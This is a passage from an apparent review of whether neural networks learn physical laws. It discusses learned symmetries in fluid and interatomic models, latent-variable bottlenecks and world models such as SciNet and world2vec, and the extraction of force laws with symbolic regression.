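Amarel, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators*, show how closely the symmetries a network learns can match those in its data. They trained two kinds of fluid model without adding rotated or shifted copies of the training data. Both learned translation symmetry, with a median error of around 1 per cent or less, although some of the starting flows were not evenly distributed in space. A square grid has eight rotations and reflections, all symmetries of the Navier–Stokes equations. The starting flows in the Navier–Stokes dataset respected only four of these, and the models learned only those four.

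The team also measured whether a training step on one example reduced the error on a transformed copy. The reduction was weak where the models had failed to learn a symmetry, so they were in effect learning a flow and its rotated copy as separate problems.

Turbulence can supply some of the missing orientations because its eddies point in many directions. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sharpen coarse pictures of flow in a channel. The equations of fluid flow have no preferred direction, but the channel's walls impose some on the flow. The networks became more equivariant when trained on more data, and when trained on data from the middle of the channel, where the eddies' orientations are more evenly mixed than near the walls. They were also more equivariant at small scales, where turbulence tends to lose its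 preferred directions.

Networks with lower equivariance error also did better on new flows. An exactly equivariant network did best on all the generalisation tests, although it had only 246,368 parameters and the ordinary network had 1,791,238.

### Do large models need built-in symmetry?

The main dispute is over interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Some have rotational symmetry built in, while others learn it from randomly rotated training examples, a technique called data augmentation.

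Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, argue that rotation is learnable at scale but that some other symmetries are not. They estimated how many transformed copies of each structure a network would need:

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Translation within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
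| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

The unconstrained model, PET, still has symmetry under translation and reordering built in. On a test of finding stable materials, where a perfect score is 1, PET scored 0.924 and the equivariant model eSEN scored 0.925. On a set of molecules, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five.

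In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how well a PET model had learned rotational symmetry. Its median equivariance error was 10 per cent of its total error for energy, 31 per cent for forces and 26 per cent for stress. The model learned the symmetry of the forces suddenly, after about 20 passes through the data.

However, PET failed completely on a component of molecules' electron density that varies rapidly with direction. After 2,000 passes, it predicted zero everywhere. Its equivariance error had fallen, because zero is the same in every orientation. Giving the network more detailed angular information as input solved the problem.

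Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reach the opposite conclusion about scale. They found that error falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of 0.142 for an unconstrained network and 0.403 for eSEN, so halving the error takes about 130 times as much computation for the unconstrained network and under 6 times as much for eSEN. Adding a penalty for asymmetry did not improve the exponent. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) instead uses a training objective that encourages equivariance in a transformer's internal features.

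The difference in exponents is large, but the networks differed in more than symmetry. The unconstrained one was a plain message-passing network, in which atoms exchange information with their neighbours, whereas PET processes each neighbourhood with a transformer. PET's results suggest that part of the gap comes from the choice of unconstrained network. In particle physics, the advantage of built-in symmetry can be small. For identifying top quarks, Yang and colleagues quote accuracies of 94.0 per cent for a network with Lorentz symmetry, 93.4 per cent for a version without it, and 92.2 per cent for a network built around ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the wrong symmetry for this task.

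How well a network appears to have learned a symmetry also depends on the metric. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, scored 64 pretrained potentials on rotational symmetry. Most of those with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98, while PET scored close to 0. The score falls steeply as the deviation from symmetry grows, to 0.37 at a deviation of 0.001 and to 0.001 at a deviation of 0.007. A PET model can therefore score close to 0 even if its asymmetry is small compared with its other errors.

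Small asymmetries matter most when they build up over many steps. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) tested a neural operator for fluids that was trained on augmented data. Its equivariance error was 1.4 per cent of the change in one step. Starting from a symmetric flow, the network created an asymmetry of amplitude 0.024 in the first step, which grew to 0.17 after 10 steps and 0.84 after 100. A real flow can amplify an existing asymmetry, but the exact equations would never create one. An exactly equivariant version trained on 16 simulations had a lower one-step error than the augmented network trained on 256.

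For simulations of atoms, Bigi and colleagues recommend rotating the structure randomly at every step, so that the errors don't keep pushing in the same direction. They also note that asymmetry can be harmless or even useful. In one unstable crystal form of titanium, the forces on every atom cancel by symmetry, so an equivariant model leaves the crystal as it is. PET's slight asymmetry pushed the crystal into a more stable form.

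Learned rotational symmetry is therefore good enough for many predictions about atoms, but exact symmetry is safer when a long simulation has to preserve it. Learning to conserve energy seems harder. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested whether the forces from two versions of the potential ORB-v3 were consistent with a single energy function. The version that derives forces from a predicted energy scored 0.82, and the one that predicts forces directly scored 0.21.

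### Symmetric forces can still be wrong

A network can be symmetric over its training range and asymmetric outside it. For example, a network trained on distances up to 2 might return the correct spring force (−x, −y) within that range and (−x, −1.1y) beyond it. Rotation tests within distance 2 would not detect the error. Gruver and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, which were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images unlike anything in training.

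Built-in equivariance holds at every distance, but it also holds for random weights, so it isn't evidence of learning. Neither is a Hamiltonian network's conservation of its own energy. A network trained with augmentation does learn the symmetry, but it learns it from transformed examples that researchers added because they already knew the symmetry. The fluid models of Amarel and McConkey are better evidence that networks can learn a symmetry from physical data, because some of them learned it without augmentation.

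Even exact symmetry leaves much of a force law open. In a plane, every rotationally equivariant force around a fixed centre has the form

f = a(r) (x, y) + b(r) (−y, x)

where r is the distance from the centre. Requiring reflection symmetry as well removes the second term, so the force must point directly towards or away from the centre. But a(r) can be any function. An inverse-square attraction, an inverse-cube attraction and a repulsion all pass the same symmetry tests. They also all conserve angular momentum, so a planet would sweep out equal areas in equal times under any of them.

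Telling these laws apart requires a test that varies the distance. Quadrupling the radius of a planet's circular orbit makes the period 8 times as long under an inverse-square attraction and 16 times as long under an inverse-cube one.

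## Can a narrow internal code recover the right physical variables?

A law of motion relates variables such as position and velocity. Most of the networks discussed so far received those variables or something close to them, but a camera or a telescope doesn't supply them directly. Some researchers have therefore built networks with a bottleneck. An encoder compresses the observations into a few numbers, called latent variables, and a second network, the decoder, must produce its output from those numbers alone. They then check whether the numbers match the variables physicists use.

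### SciNet

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built an early example called SciNet. Its encoder reads an observation, such as a series of positions. Its decoder receives the latent variables together with a question, such as where a pendulum will be at time t, and outputs an answer. Training minimises

loss = (answer − correct answer)² + (β/2) Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ²)

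For each latent variable i, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that distribution. The second term is smallest when μᵢ is 0 and σᵢ is 1 for every observation, which makes the variable pure noise. Storing information in a variable therefore adds a penalty, which β scales. Minimising the term also pushes the latent variables towards statistical independence.

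In one experiment, SciNet received 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum and predicted later ones to within 2 per cent of the amplitude. One of its three latent variables followed the damping, another followed the stiffness, and the third stayed almost constant. The simulation varied stiffness and damping independently, which helped the network separate them. If stiffer pendulums had also been more heavily damped, training would have favoured some other pair of variables. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume uncorrelated sampling.

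In another experiment, a free particle hits a particle on a rotating rod. With all masses and lengths set to 1, conservation of angular momentum gives

rod's later speed of rotation = J + free particle's later sideways velocity

where J is the total angular momentum. SciNet received both particles' paths before the collision. The question gave it the free particle's path afterwards, and it had to locate the other particle. Its single latent variable stored J. But the correct answer depends on the earlier paths only through J, so any single number that gives the right answers must be J or a recoding of it. The choice of question and the size of the bottleneck had largely determined the result.

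### Angles seen from the Sun

SciNet's best-known result concerns the solar system. The network received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, taken from 3,665 simulated weekly observations, and had to predict those directions for up to 50 weeks ahead. Each of its two latent variables could change only by a fixed amount per week.

Seen from Earth, Mars regularly slows down and reverses, so its direction can't change by a constant amount each week. Seen from the Sun, Earth advances about 6.9° a week and Mars about 3.7°. SciNet's latent variables were linear combinations of these two heliocentric angles, and its predictions were accurate to within 0.4 per cent of a full circle.

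The network changed coordinates, since its data contained only views from Earth. But Iten and colleagues had chosen to use two variables, circular orbits and a rule that advanced each variable by a fixed step, which left few alternatives. The input also practically contained one of the two angles, because the Sun's direction from Earth is exactly opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun. On its real, elliptical orbit, Mars runs up to about 11° ahead of or behind steady motion, so the fixed-step rule would not have produced Mars's true angle.

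Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, replaced the fixed-step rule with a differential equation that the network learns for its latent variables. They trained versions with one to four variables and chose two, the smallest number that didn't raise the error much. The variables were again linear combinations of the heliocentric angles, and the learned rates of change were constant. The fixed-step rule was therefore unnecessary, although the simulated orbits were still circular.

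### Counting variables in video

The size of a bottleneck is informative only if the decoder is smooth. Otherwise one number could hold two, for example by interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 to make 0.1324. Iten and colleagues proved that with a smooth decoder, the code needs at least as many latent variables as there are independent quantities that affect the answers.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, used video to estimate how many variables are needed to describe a physical system. They first compressed the frames into fairly long codes and measured the dimension of the region those codes filled. A second network then compressed the codes to that many variables.

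For a double pendulum, which has two angles and two angular velocities, the estimate was 4.7 variables. The team rounded this to four instead of five by taking the nearest even number, which suits systems where every position has a velocity. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), two of the four extracted variables roughly matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, and found no good match. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

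A follow-up, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), trained the variables to change smoothly over time so that the researchers could also fit a rule for the variables' rates of change.

### Why the variables aren't unique

The restarts illustrate a general problem. A spring with unit mass and stiffness obeys dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x. Suppose a network stores the sum p = x + v and the difference q = x − v instead. Then

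dp/dt = v − x = −q

dq/dt = v + x = p

The variables p and q determine position and velocity exactly, so every prediction is the same. The new equations are as short as the old ones, so a preference for simple laws doesn't favor either pair. A network could equally store x³ and v, or any other invertible recoding.

The variables are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them, perhaps up to some harmless change. Requiring the variables to be independent isn't enough to identify them when the observations mix them nonlinearly, so researchers have to add other assumptions.

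One option is to assume that Gaussian noise of constant size disturbs the state at every step, as González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024) do in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*. If a code stretched one region of the state space, disturbances there would look larger than elsewhere, and the training objective would penalise the mismatch. They prove that with unlimited data and perfect training, the code equals Lx + b, where x is the true state, L is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed offset. The learned dynamics are then the true dynamics written in the code's coordinates. The proof also requires that the observations determine the state and that the dynamics can be run backwards.

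In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) analyse a method that gives successive observations similar codes while keeping the codes' overall distribution Gaussian. Suppose each true variable is Gaussian and has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. A purely quadratic function of it has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a cubic one has 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive codes less alike, so the best code is a rotation or reflection of the true variables. Klindt and colleagues proved that, among the worlds they consider, only Gaussian variables give this guarantee. However, they assume that each variable evolves independently of the others, so the theorem doesn't cover even a pendulum, whose position changes according to its velocity.

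Both theorems still allow a code to replace position and velocity with their sum and difference, which, after rescaling, are a reflection of the original pair. To identify each variable separately, *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) uses actions that alter how the variables evolve, much as an experimenter separates causes by changing one thing at a time.

### Faithful latent world models

Another response is to accept any recoding of the state, provided that nothing is lost and the dynamics are right. Rodrigo Gonzalez Laiz and Steffen Schneider do this in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*. They call a model with an encoder and learned latent dynamics faithful if it meets two conditions once it has seen enough frames:

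- **Dynamics equivariance:** predicting the next code from the current code and action gives the same result as letting the real system move and encoding what happens.
- **State sufficiency:** two different physical states never have the same code.

The second condition is necessary because an encoder that gave every frame the same code would make prediction trivial.

To measure the first condition, they encode the start of an episode, roll the latent dynamics forward H steps using the recorded actions, and compute the R² between the result and the code of the real observations at that step. This R² is the latent rollout consistency, or LRC. For the second condition, they train probes to read the physical state from the codes.

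The experiments tested three models. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards, TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards without reconstructing observations, and LeWM learns only to predict its own future codes. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Each model had one version trained on the simulator's true state and another trained on pixels.

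Position errors were mostly 0 to 7 per cent of those of a control probe trained on shuffled targets, while velocity errors were 3 to 22 per cent. The CartPole results show how much worse the pixel versions were:

| Model | LRC at 10 steps, from state | From pixels | From pixels plus true velocity | Velocity error, from state | From pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
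| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

A single frame contains no velocity, so the encoder has to estimate it by comparing frames, which magnifies small errors in position. If two positions recorded 0.02 seconds apart are each off by 1 millimetre, the velocity can be off by 10 centimetres per second. Supplying the true velocity to the encoder helped TD-MPC2 and LeWM but not DreamerV3, possibly because only part of DreamerV3 received it.

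LeWM could also fail when its input included velocity information. In another test, CartPole's full state, including the velocities, passed through a fixed invertible network before reaching LeWM. The network preserved all the information, but with two or more layers of mixing, LeWM could no longer solve the task.

TD-MPC2 did not need good latent dynamics to control a system well. It also learns to estimate future reward and choose actions, and these parts can compensate for poor predictions. Without these parts, planning with the latent dynamics alone, the versions trained on the true state still scored about 900 out of 1,000 on the pendulum and CartPole, while the pixel versions reached only about 550 and 400. In a larger TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, reward and LRC were uncorrelated (−0.11).

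LRC depends on each model's own code, so a code full of unpredictable but irrelevant detail would score badly even if its physical content were right. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also decoded the predictions into physical states. The two measures largely agreed (rank correlation 0.81), although the pixel models looked somewhat less bad on the physical measure.

According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This claim is too strong for the version of LeWM trained on the true state, which had an LRC of 99.9 per cent after 30 CartPole steps and a reward of 757. The claim is much better supported for the pixel versions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2.

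### world2vec

*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to correct these failures. The model learns the rate of change of its code and uses Euler's method to step forward. Schneider is also an author of this paper, so the model that scores well on LRC comes from the group that introduced LRC.

Training compares the rollout with the encoded observations over 10 to 40 steps, which penalizes errors that build up. A separate loss term keeps the codes spread out. The model has about 300,000 parameters and learned from 200,000 frames of random actions in each environment, without rewards. To control a system, the researchers give the model images of the goal and search for actions that bring the predicted code close to the goal's code.

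| Model, trained on pixels | LRC after 1 second | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, contrastive version | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The improvement in LRC is large, but a high LRC isn't always enough for planning. When the team trained LeWM on their own Reacher data, its LRC rose to 95.2 per cent, but its reward was only 21. They suggest that planning led LeWM into states that were rare under random actions.

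World2vec also fails to control CartPole from pixels, and its codes there don't clearly meet the group's definition of faithfulness. One version predicted its own code well, with an LRC of 88.9 per cent, but a decoder recovered only 38.9 per cent of the variance in the true state, so much of the state was missing from the code or hard to recover. With the contrastive version, the decoder recovered 79.8 per cent.

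### Equations for 71 attractors

Schmidt and colleagues also tested world2vec on 71 chaotic systems. The observations were lists of 50 numbers, not videos, and a fixed random network computed these numbers from the true state. In one version, the learned rate of change was a polynomial in the latent variables, so that researchers could read it as an equation.

Accuracy varied widely between systems and depended on added noise, though the paper describes the result as accurate system identification across the benchmark. For the polynomial version, the median R² for recovering the true state through a linear map was about 0.7 without noise and about 0.97 with the most noise. This fits the theory, in which random disturbances make the variables identifiable. But many physical systems have little such noise, and an experimenter can't always add it.

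The researchers also supplied the right number of latent variables and the polynomial's maximum degree. To display a recovered equation, they took the ten systems with the best rollouts and picked the one whose equations agreed most closely between training runs. They then used the true states to convert the equation into the textbook variables and dropped the small terms. With an unknown system, they could still have chosen the most consistent equation, but they couldn't have converted it this way.

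### How much did the researchers decide?

The number of variables is the easiest design choice to base on the data. Li, Gu and Wu found it by comparing errors, and Chen, Huang and colleagues came close using video alone. But the network can't make up for missing variation in the data, and what the code should store depends on the questions the network has to answer. For example, the code needs a planet's own mass only if the questions cover the force on the planet as well as its path.

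These experiments support only the limited claim that networks can find a usable description of a system's state without being given its variables. The match with textbook variables depends largely on the researchers' choices. In SciNet's collision experiment, their setup allowed only one answer. The heliocentric result is more impressive because the network had to work out Mars's angle from observations made on a moving Earth, and the result held even without the fixed-step rule.

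## Can the learned law be extracted as an equation?

Once a network predicts well, researchers can try to replace part of it with a short formula. When Vafa and colleagues did this with their transformer trained on orbits, they got five unrelated, physically meaningless force laws. Others have extracted Newton's law of gravitation from networks trained on planetary motion. They succeeded largely because they designed the networks so that one component had to represent the force between two bodies.

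### How symbolic regression works

Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes PySR, a symbolic regression program that looks for accurate, short formulas by imitating natural selection. PySR stores each formula as a tree. For example, (m₁ × m₂)/(r × r) has four variable symbols and three operations, so its tree has seven nodes and its complexity is 7. The search works as follows:

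1. Create several populations of short random formulas.
2. Draw a small group from a population and pick a winner, usually the formula with the best balance of accuracy and complexity.
3. Change a copy of the winner at random, for example by replacing × with +, or swap branches between two winners. The new formulas replace the oldest ones.
4. From time to time, simplify the algebra, tune the constants and move good formulas between populations.
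5. Keep a record of the most accurate formula at each complexity.

The result is a list of formulas in which accuracy improves with length. To choose one, researchers often use a score that compares each formula with the next simpler one on the list:

score = −(change in ln error) / (change in complexity)

If two extra nodes halve the error, the score is 0.35. If they reduce it by only 2 per cent, the score is 0.01, and the extra length is probably not worthwhile.

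### Why messages become forces

This search quickly becomes impractical for systems of many bodies, because each body adds several variables. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, therefore trained a graph network first and searched for formulas afterwards. In a graph network each particle is a node, and edges connect the particles that interact. An edge network φₑ takes the properties of a particle i and a neighbour j and outputs a message, which is a list of numbers. The graph network adds up the messages sent to i, and a node network φᵥ turns the sum into i's acceleration:

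acceleration of i = φᵥ(vᵢ, Σⱼ φₑ(vᵢ, vⱼ))

Here vᵢ stands for the particle's own properties, such as mass and position. Newtonian mechanics has the same form, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. But the training data contain only accelerations, so the messages don't have to be forces.

Cranmer and colleagues showed why they nevertheless come close. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, and ignore mass, so that acceleration equals force. A single neighbour with message e₁ exerts the force f₁ = φᵥ(e₁). With two neighbours, both the forces and the messages add up, so

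φᵥ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φᵥ(e₁) + φᵥ(e₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear, so it multiplies the message by a matrix. If the message has as many numbers as the force has components, the matrix is square. It must also be invertible, because the force on the particle can point in any direction. Each message is then the inverse matrix times the force, so every number in it is a linear combination of the force components.

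A nonlinear code would not work. If each message were the cube of the force, two neighbours pulling the same way with forces of 1 and 2 would send 1 and 8, which add up to 9. A single neighbour pulling with a force of 2.08 would also send 9, so the node network couldn't distinguish a total force of 3 from one of 2.08.

But if a message has 100 numbers, the matrix has no inverse. Many different messages produce the same force, and they can contain arbitrary extra information that the node network ignores. Cranmer and colleagues therefore either limited the message to two or three numbers or added a penalty that pushed most of its numbers towards zero.

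### Springs, gravity and dark matter

They tested this on simulations of four or eight particles. The table shows how well a linear combination of the true force components matched the strongest message components. The last column shows how often PySR recovered the force law, out of four laws in two and three dimensions.

| Message | R², springs in a plane | R², gravity in a plane | Laws recovered |
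|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no restriction | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, noise penalty like SciNet's | 0.883 | 0.770 | 4 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on their size | 1.000 | 0.990 | 6 of 8 |
| As many numbers as force components | 1.000 | 0.993 | 8 of 8 |

The unrestricted network predicted the springs' accelerations about as well as the last two networks. It presumably also represented the force, but spread over many components, so the search couldn't find it. The review *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) credits such extractions to the "inherent interpretability of vector messages as forces". But the unrestricted network's messages were also vectors, so restricting the messages seems to matter more than making them vectors.

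For springs with a natural length of 1, one message component came out as

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the differences in position. This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is a spring force that vanishes at r = 1. The small constant is harmless. With a fixed number of neighbours, the node network can subtract its total.

For gravity in three dimensions, one component was (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)m₂/r³. This falls off as the inverse square, because Δx/r and Δy/r only give the direction. But it contains only the neighbour's mass m₂, whereas Newton's force also depends on the particle's own mass m₁. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) repeated the experiment and found the same omission. They point out that the messages can encode accelerations instead of forces, in which case the node network doesn't need to divide by m₁. The predictions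 are identical, so we can't tell from accuracy which the network represents.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known formula. In a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 halos (clumps of dark matter), they predicted the density around each halo from the properties of nearby halos. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

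The new formula is less novel than this suggests. It divides each neighbour's contribution by a term that grows as distance to the power 20.3, so it counts neighbours within a certain radius and almost ignores the rest. The hand-made formula also adds up the mass within a fixed radius, but it has three adjustable constants and the new one has seven. The new formula describes a statistical pattern at one moment, not a law of motion.

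### Gravity from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the real solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used data from NASA's Horizons service, which gave the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every 30 minutes. They trained on 30 years of data and tested on the next three. Horizons computes these positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so the data are cleaner than raw telescope measurements and already reflect the known law.

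The researchers did not supply the masses or the gravitational constant. They did build in a lot of physics:

- **Newton's second law:** the network divides the total message by one trainable number per body, which therefore acts as its mass.
- **Newton's third law:** the network computes one message per pair and reverses its sign for the other body.
- **Pairwise forces:** the messages add up, and they depend only on the two bodies' relative position and masses.
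- **Rotational symmetry:** the researchers rotated the data randomly during training.
- **Convenient variables:** distances entered the network on a logarithmic scale, and the formula search received the distance r as a ready-made input.

The two laws of motion remove the ambiguity that Tan and colleagues describe. The Sun and a planet exert equal and opposite forces on each other, but their accelerations are very different, so messages that are equal and opposite can't be accelerations.

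PySR tested over a hundred million formulas against 500 samples of the network's messages. The one with the highest score was Newton's law:

F = −G m₁m₂ r⃗/r³

The learned masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the researchers replaced the edge network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The worst estimates were for bodies that barely affect any others, such as Mercury, Venus and some small moons, because a body's mass has little effect on its own path.

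The test shows that a network already given the framework of Newtonian mechanics can learn the right dependence on distance and mass, but not that a network would find the framework itself. The orbit transformer had no built-in forces and no component from which to read them.

### A force that involves three bodies at once

A sum of pairwise messages can't represent every force. The Axilrod–Teller interaction between three neutral atoms has the potential energy

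V = ν(1 + 3 cos θ₁ cos θ₂ cos θ₃) / (r₁₂r₂₃r₃₁)³

where the r's are the sides of the triangle the atoms form, the θ's are its angles and ν sets the strength. For an equilateral triangle the numerator is 11/8 and the atoms repel. For three atoms in a line it is −2 and they attract.

In *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues (2026) recovered this formula from simulated motion. They supplied the exact kinetic energy, so their Lagrangian network only had to learn the potential. They gave it the three distances and the cosines of the three angles, and trained it on accelerations, not energies. With two atoms fixed and the third placed at different positions around them, the errors were 1.3 per cent for the potential and 1.1 per cent for the acceleration. The learned potential was badly wrong when one atom was far away,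 where the force is tiny. When the learned model was used to simulate motion, the median position error reached 7.1 per cent of the initial separation, and the energy error reached 26.6 per cent.

In the main experiment, PySR returned the right formula plus a constant and a small spurious term. A harder version used recorded trajectories, from which the researchers estimated the accelerations. PySR then gave

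V = (1.016 + 3.031 cos θ₁ cos θ₂ cos θ₃) / (r₁₂r₂₃r₃₁)³ − 0.020

whose forces were within 0.9 per cent of the true ones. The researchers also added noise to the recorded positions and ran two searches, with different random seeds, at each noise level:

| Noise in positions | Error in estimated accelerations | Network's force error | Searches that found the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 2.1% | 2 of 2 |
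| 0.00001 | 27% | 5.8% | 1 of 2 |
| 0.00003 | 78% | 7.6% | 1 of 2 |

Estimating accelerations from closely spaced positions magnifies the noise, even though it is small compared with distances of at least 0.6. The network averaged much of it out. Some of the searches failed, so a researcher who didn't know the law and ran only one search could have accepted the wrong formula.

A search for an equation also can't extract what the network has missed. Argon atoms interact in threes as well as in pairs, but the pairwise forces are much stronger. At argon's actual three-body strength, the typical three-body acceleration was 0.009 in the simulation's units, while the network's typical error on the pairwise part was 0.045. The network detected the three-body force only when the researchers either made it ten times stronger or supplied the pairwise part exactly.

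### Variables, coordinates and the choice of formula

The input variables partly determine whether a short formula exists. When Kalabalık and colleagues withheld the cosines from the search, the best formula reached an R² of only about 0.4 and had no angular term. The three distances determine the angles, so no information was missing, but the law is much longer when written in distances alone. The researchers say they assumed no functional form, yet they gave the search exactly the six variables that appear in the textbook formula. In their defence, a network with the same inputs learned purely pairwise forces with no spurious dependence on angles.

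Other methods restrict the possible answers more directly. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) uses sparse regression, in which researchers write a library of candidate terms and an algorithm keeps only a few. For a robot with six joints, the researchers could first remove terms they knew to be physically inadmissible. This makes the search easier, but the algorithm cannot return a term that is not in the library.

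A network's coordinates can also make a law hard to recognize. Tan and colleagues used a random linear map to turn the three variables of the Lorenz system into ten observed quantities, then trained a network to compress these back to three and learn the dynamics. The extracted equations produced the right two-lobed attractor, but they were much longer than the original equations, which have seven terms. The learned coordinates explain some of the extra length. However, two of the three equations contain cubic terms, which must be errors because no linear change of coordinates can produce them from the quadratic Lorenz equations.

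Formulas that look different can also be equivalent. The angles of any triangle satisfy

cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + 2 cos θ₁ cos θ₂ cos θ₃ = 1

so the Axilrod–Teller numerator also equals 5/2 − (3/2)(cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃), and different searches may return either version. The more serious case is when formulas agree only on the data, as an inverse-square and an inverse-cube force would if every training orbit were a circle of the same radius. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) proves a related result for partial differential equations. With complete measurements, its method finds a law consistent with the data, but finding the one true law requires a further condition that rules out such alternatives.

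Finally, someone has to choose from the list. For one message in Cranmer and colleagues' gravity simulation, the search returned eleven formulas, including these:

| Complexity | Formula | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 914 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160 | 0.44 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42 | 0.25 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
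| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The formula of complexity 12 has the best score, by a narrow margin. It has the right dependence on mass and distance but omits the Δx part, and its error is almost nine times that of the formula of complexity 20. Both formulas indicate the same law here, but their scores are so close that a slightly different measure of complexity would change which one ranks first. Lemos and colleagues recommend treating the list as a set of candidates for further experiments.

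Researchers who already know the answer can also count successes generously. Tan and colleagues accepted a formula for electric charges that contained 1/((r + 0.036)r²) instead of 1/r³ and left out one direction.

### What does the network add?

If the data already include the right quantities, a network may be unnecessary. Cranmer ran PySR directly on data for nine historical laws, five times each. PySR found seven every time, including Newton's law of gravitation, but never found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. Cranmer counted a law as found if it appeared anywhere on PySR's list of candidate equations.

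*Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) fitted formulas directly to the orbit of Mars with another program, AI Feynman. One result was close to

r = 1/(0.664 + 0.027 sin λ + 0.056 cos λ)

where λ is the planet's angle around the Sun. This is an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.093, which matches the modern value. It is Kepler's description of the orbit, not Newton's force, because the fit related the planet's distance to its angle and not to its acceleration.

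With many bodies, the data contain only each body's total acceleration, so a direct search must find both the pairwise force and the rule for combining forces at once. If each has a billion candidate formulas, there are 10¹⁸ combinations. A graph network learns the two as separate functions, so the search can take them one at a time and consider only two billion formulas. When Cranmer and colleagues ran a direct search on raw data from six bodies, it returned meaningless formulas that fitted poorly.

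That comparison favours the graph network, though, because its design assumes that the acceleration is a sum of identical pairwise terms. The direct search received every particle's coordinates without that information. A fairer test would let the search add up each candidate formula over all pairs before comparing it with the data. Such a search might well succeed on small problems, but Lemos and colleagues expect direct searches to take orders of magnitude longer. Their network could also adjust 31 masses along with its weights, while a direct search would have to refit the masses for every candidate formula.

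A network can also smooth noisy data before the search begins, as in the three-body experiment. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) relies on this to find partial differential equations. It limits messages between neighbouring points to one or two numbers, partly to filter out noise, and then fits formulas to the messages with PySR.

The extracted formula often generalizes better than the network it came from. Lemos and colleagues' network drifted off the true orbits after several months, while the formula stayed closer. In the dark-matter study, the researchers removed the halos in the densest surroundings from the training data and then tested on them. The network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, but the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

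Lemos and colleagues' network had therefore learned only an approximation to gravity, accurate for the distances and masses in the solar system. Because the search favored short formulas, it turned this approximation into a law that also applies to galaxies.

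## Do Fourier neural operators learn something independent of the training grid?

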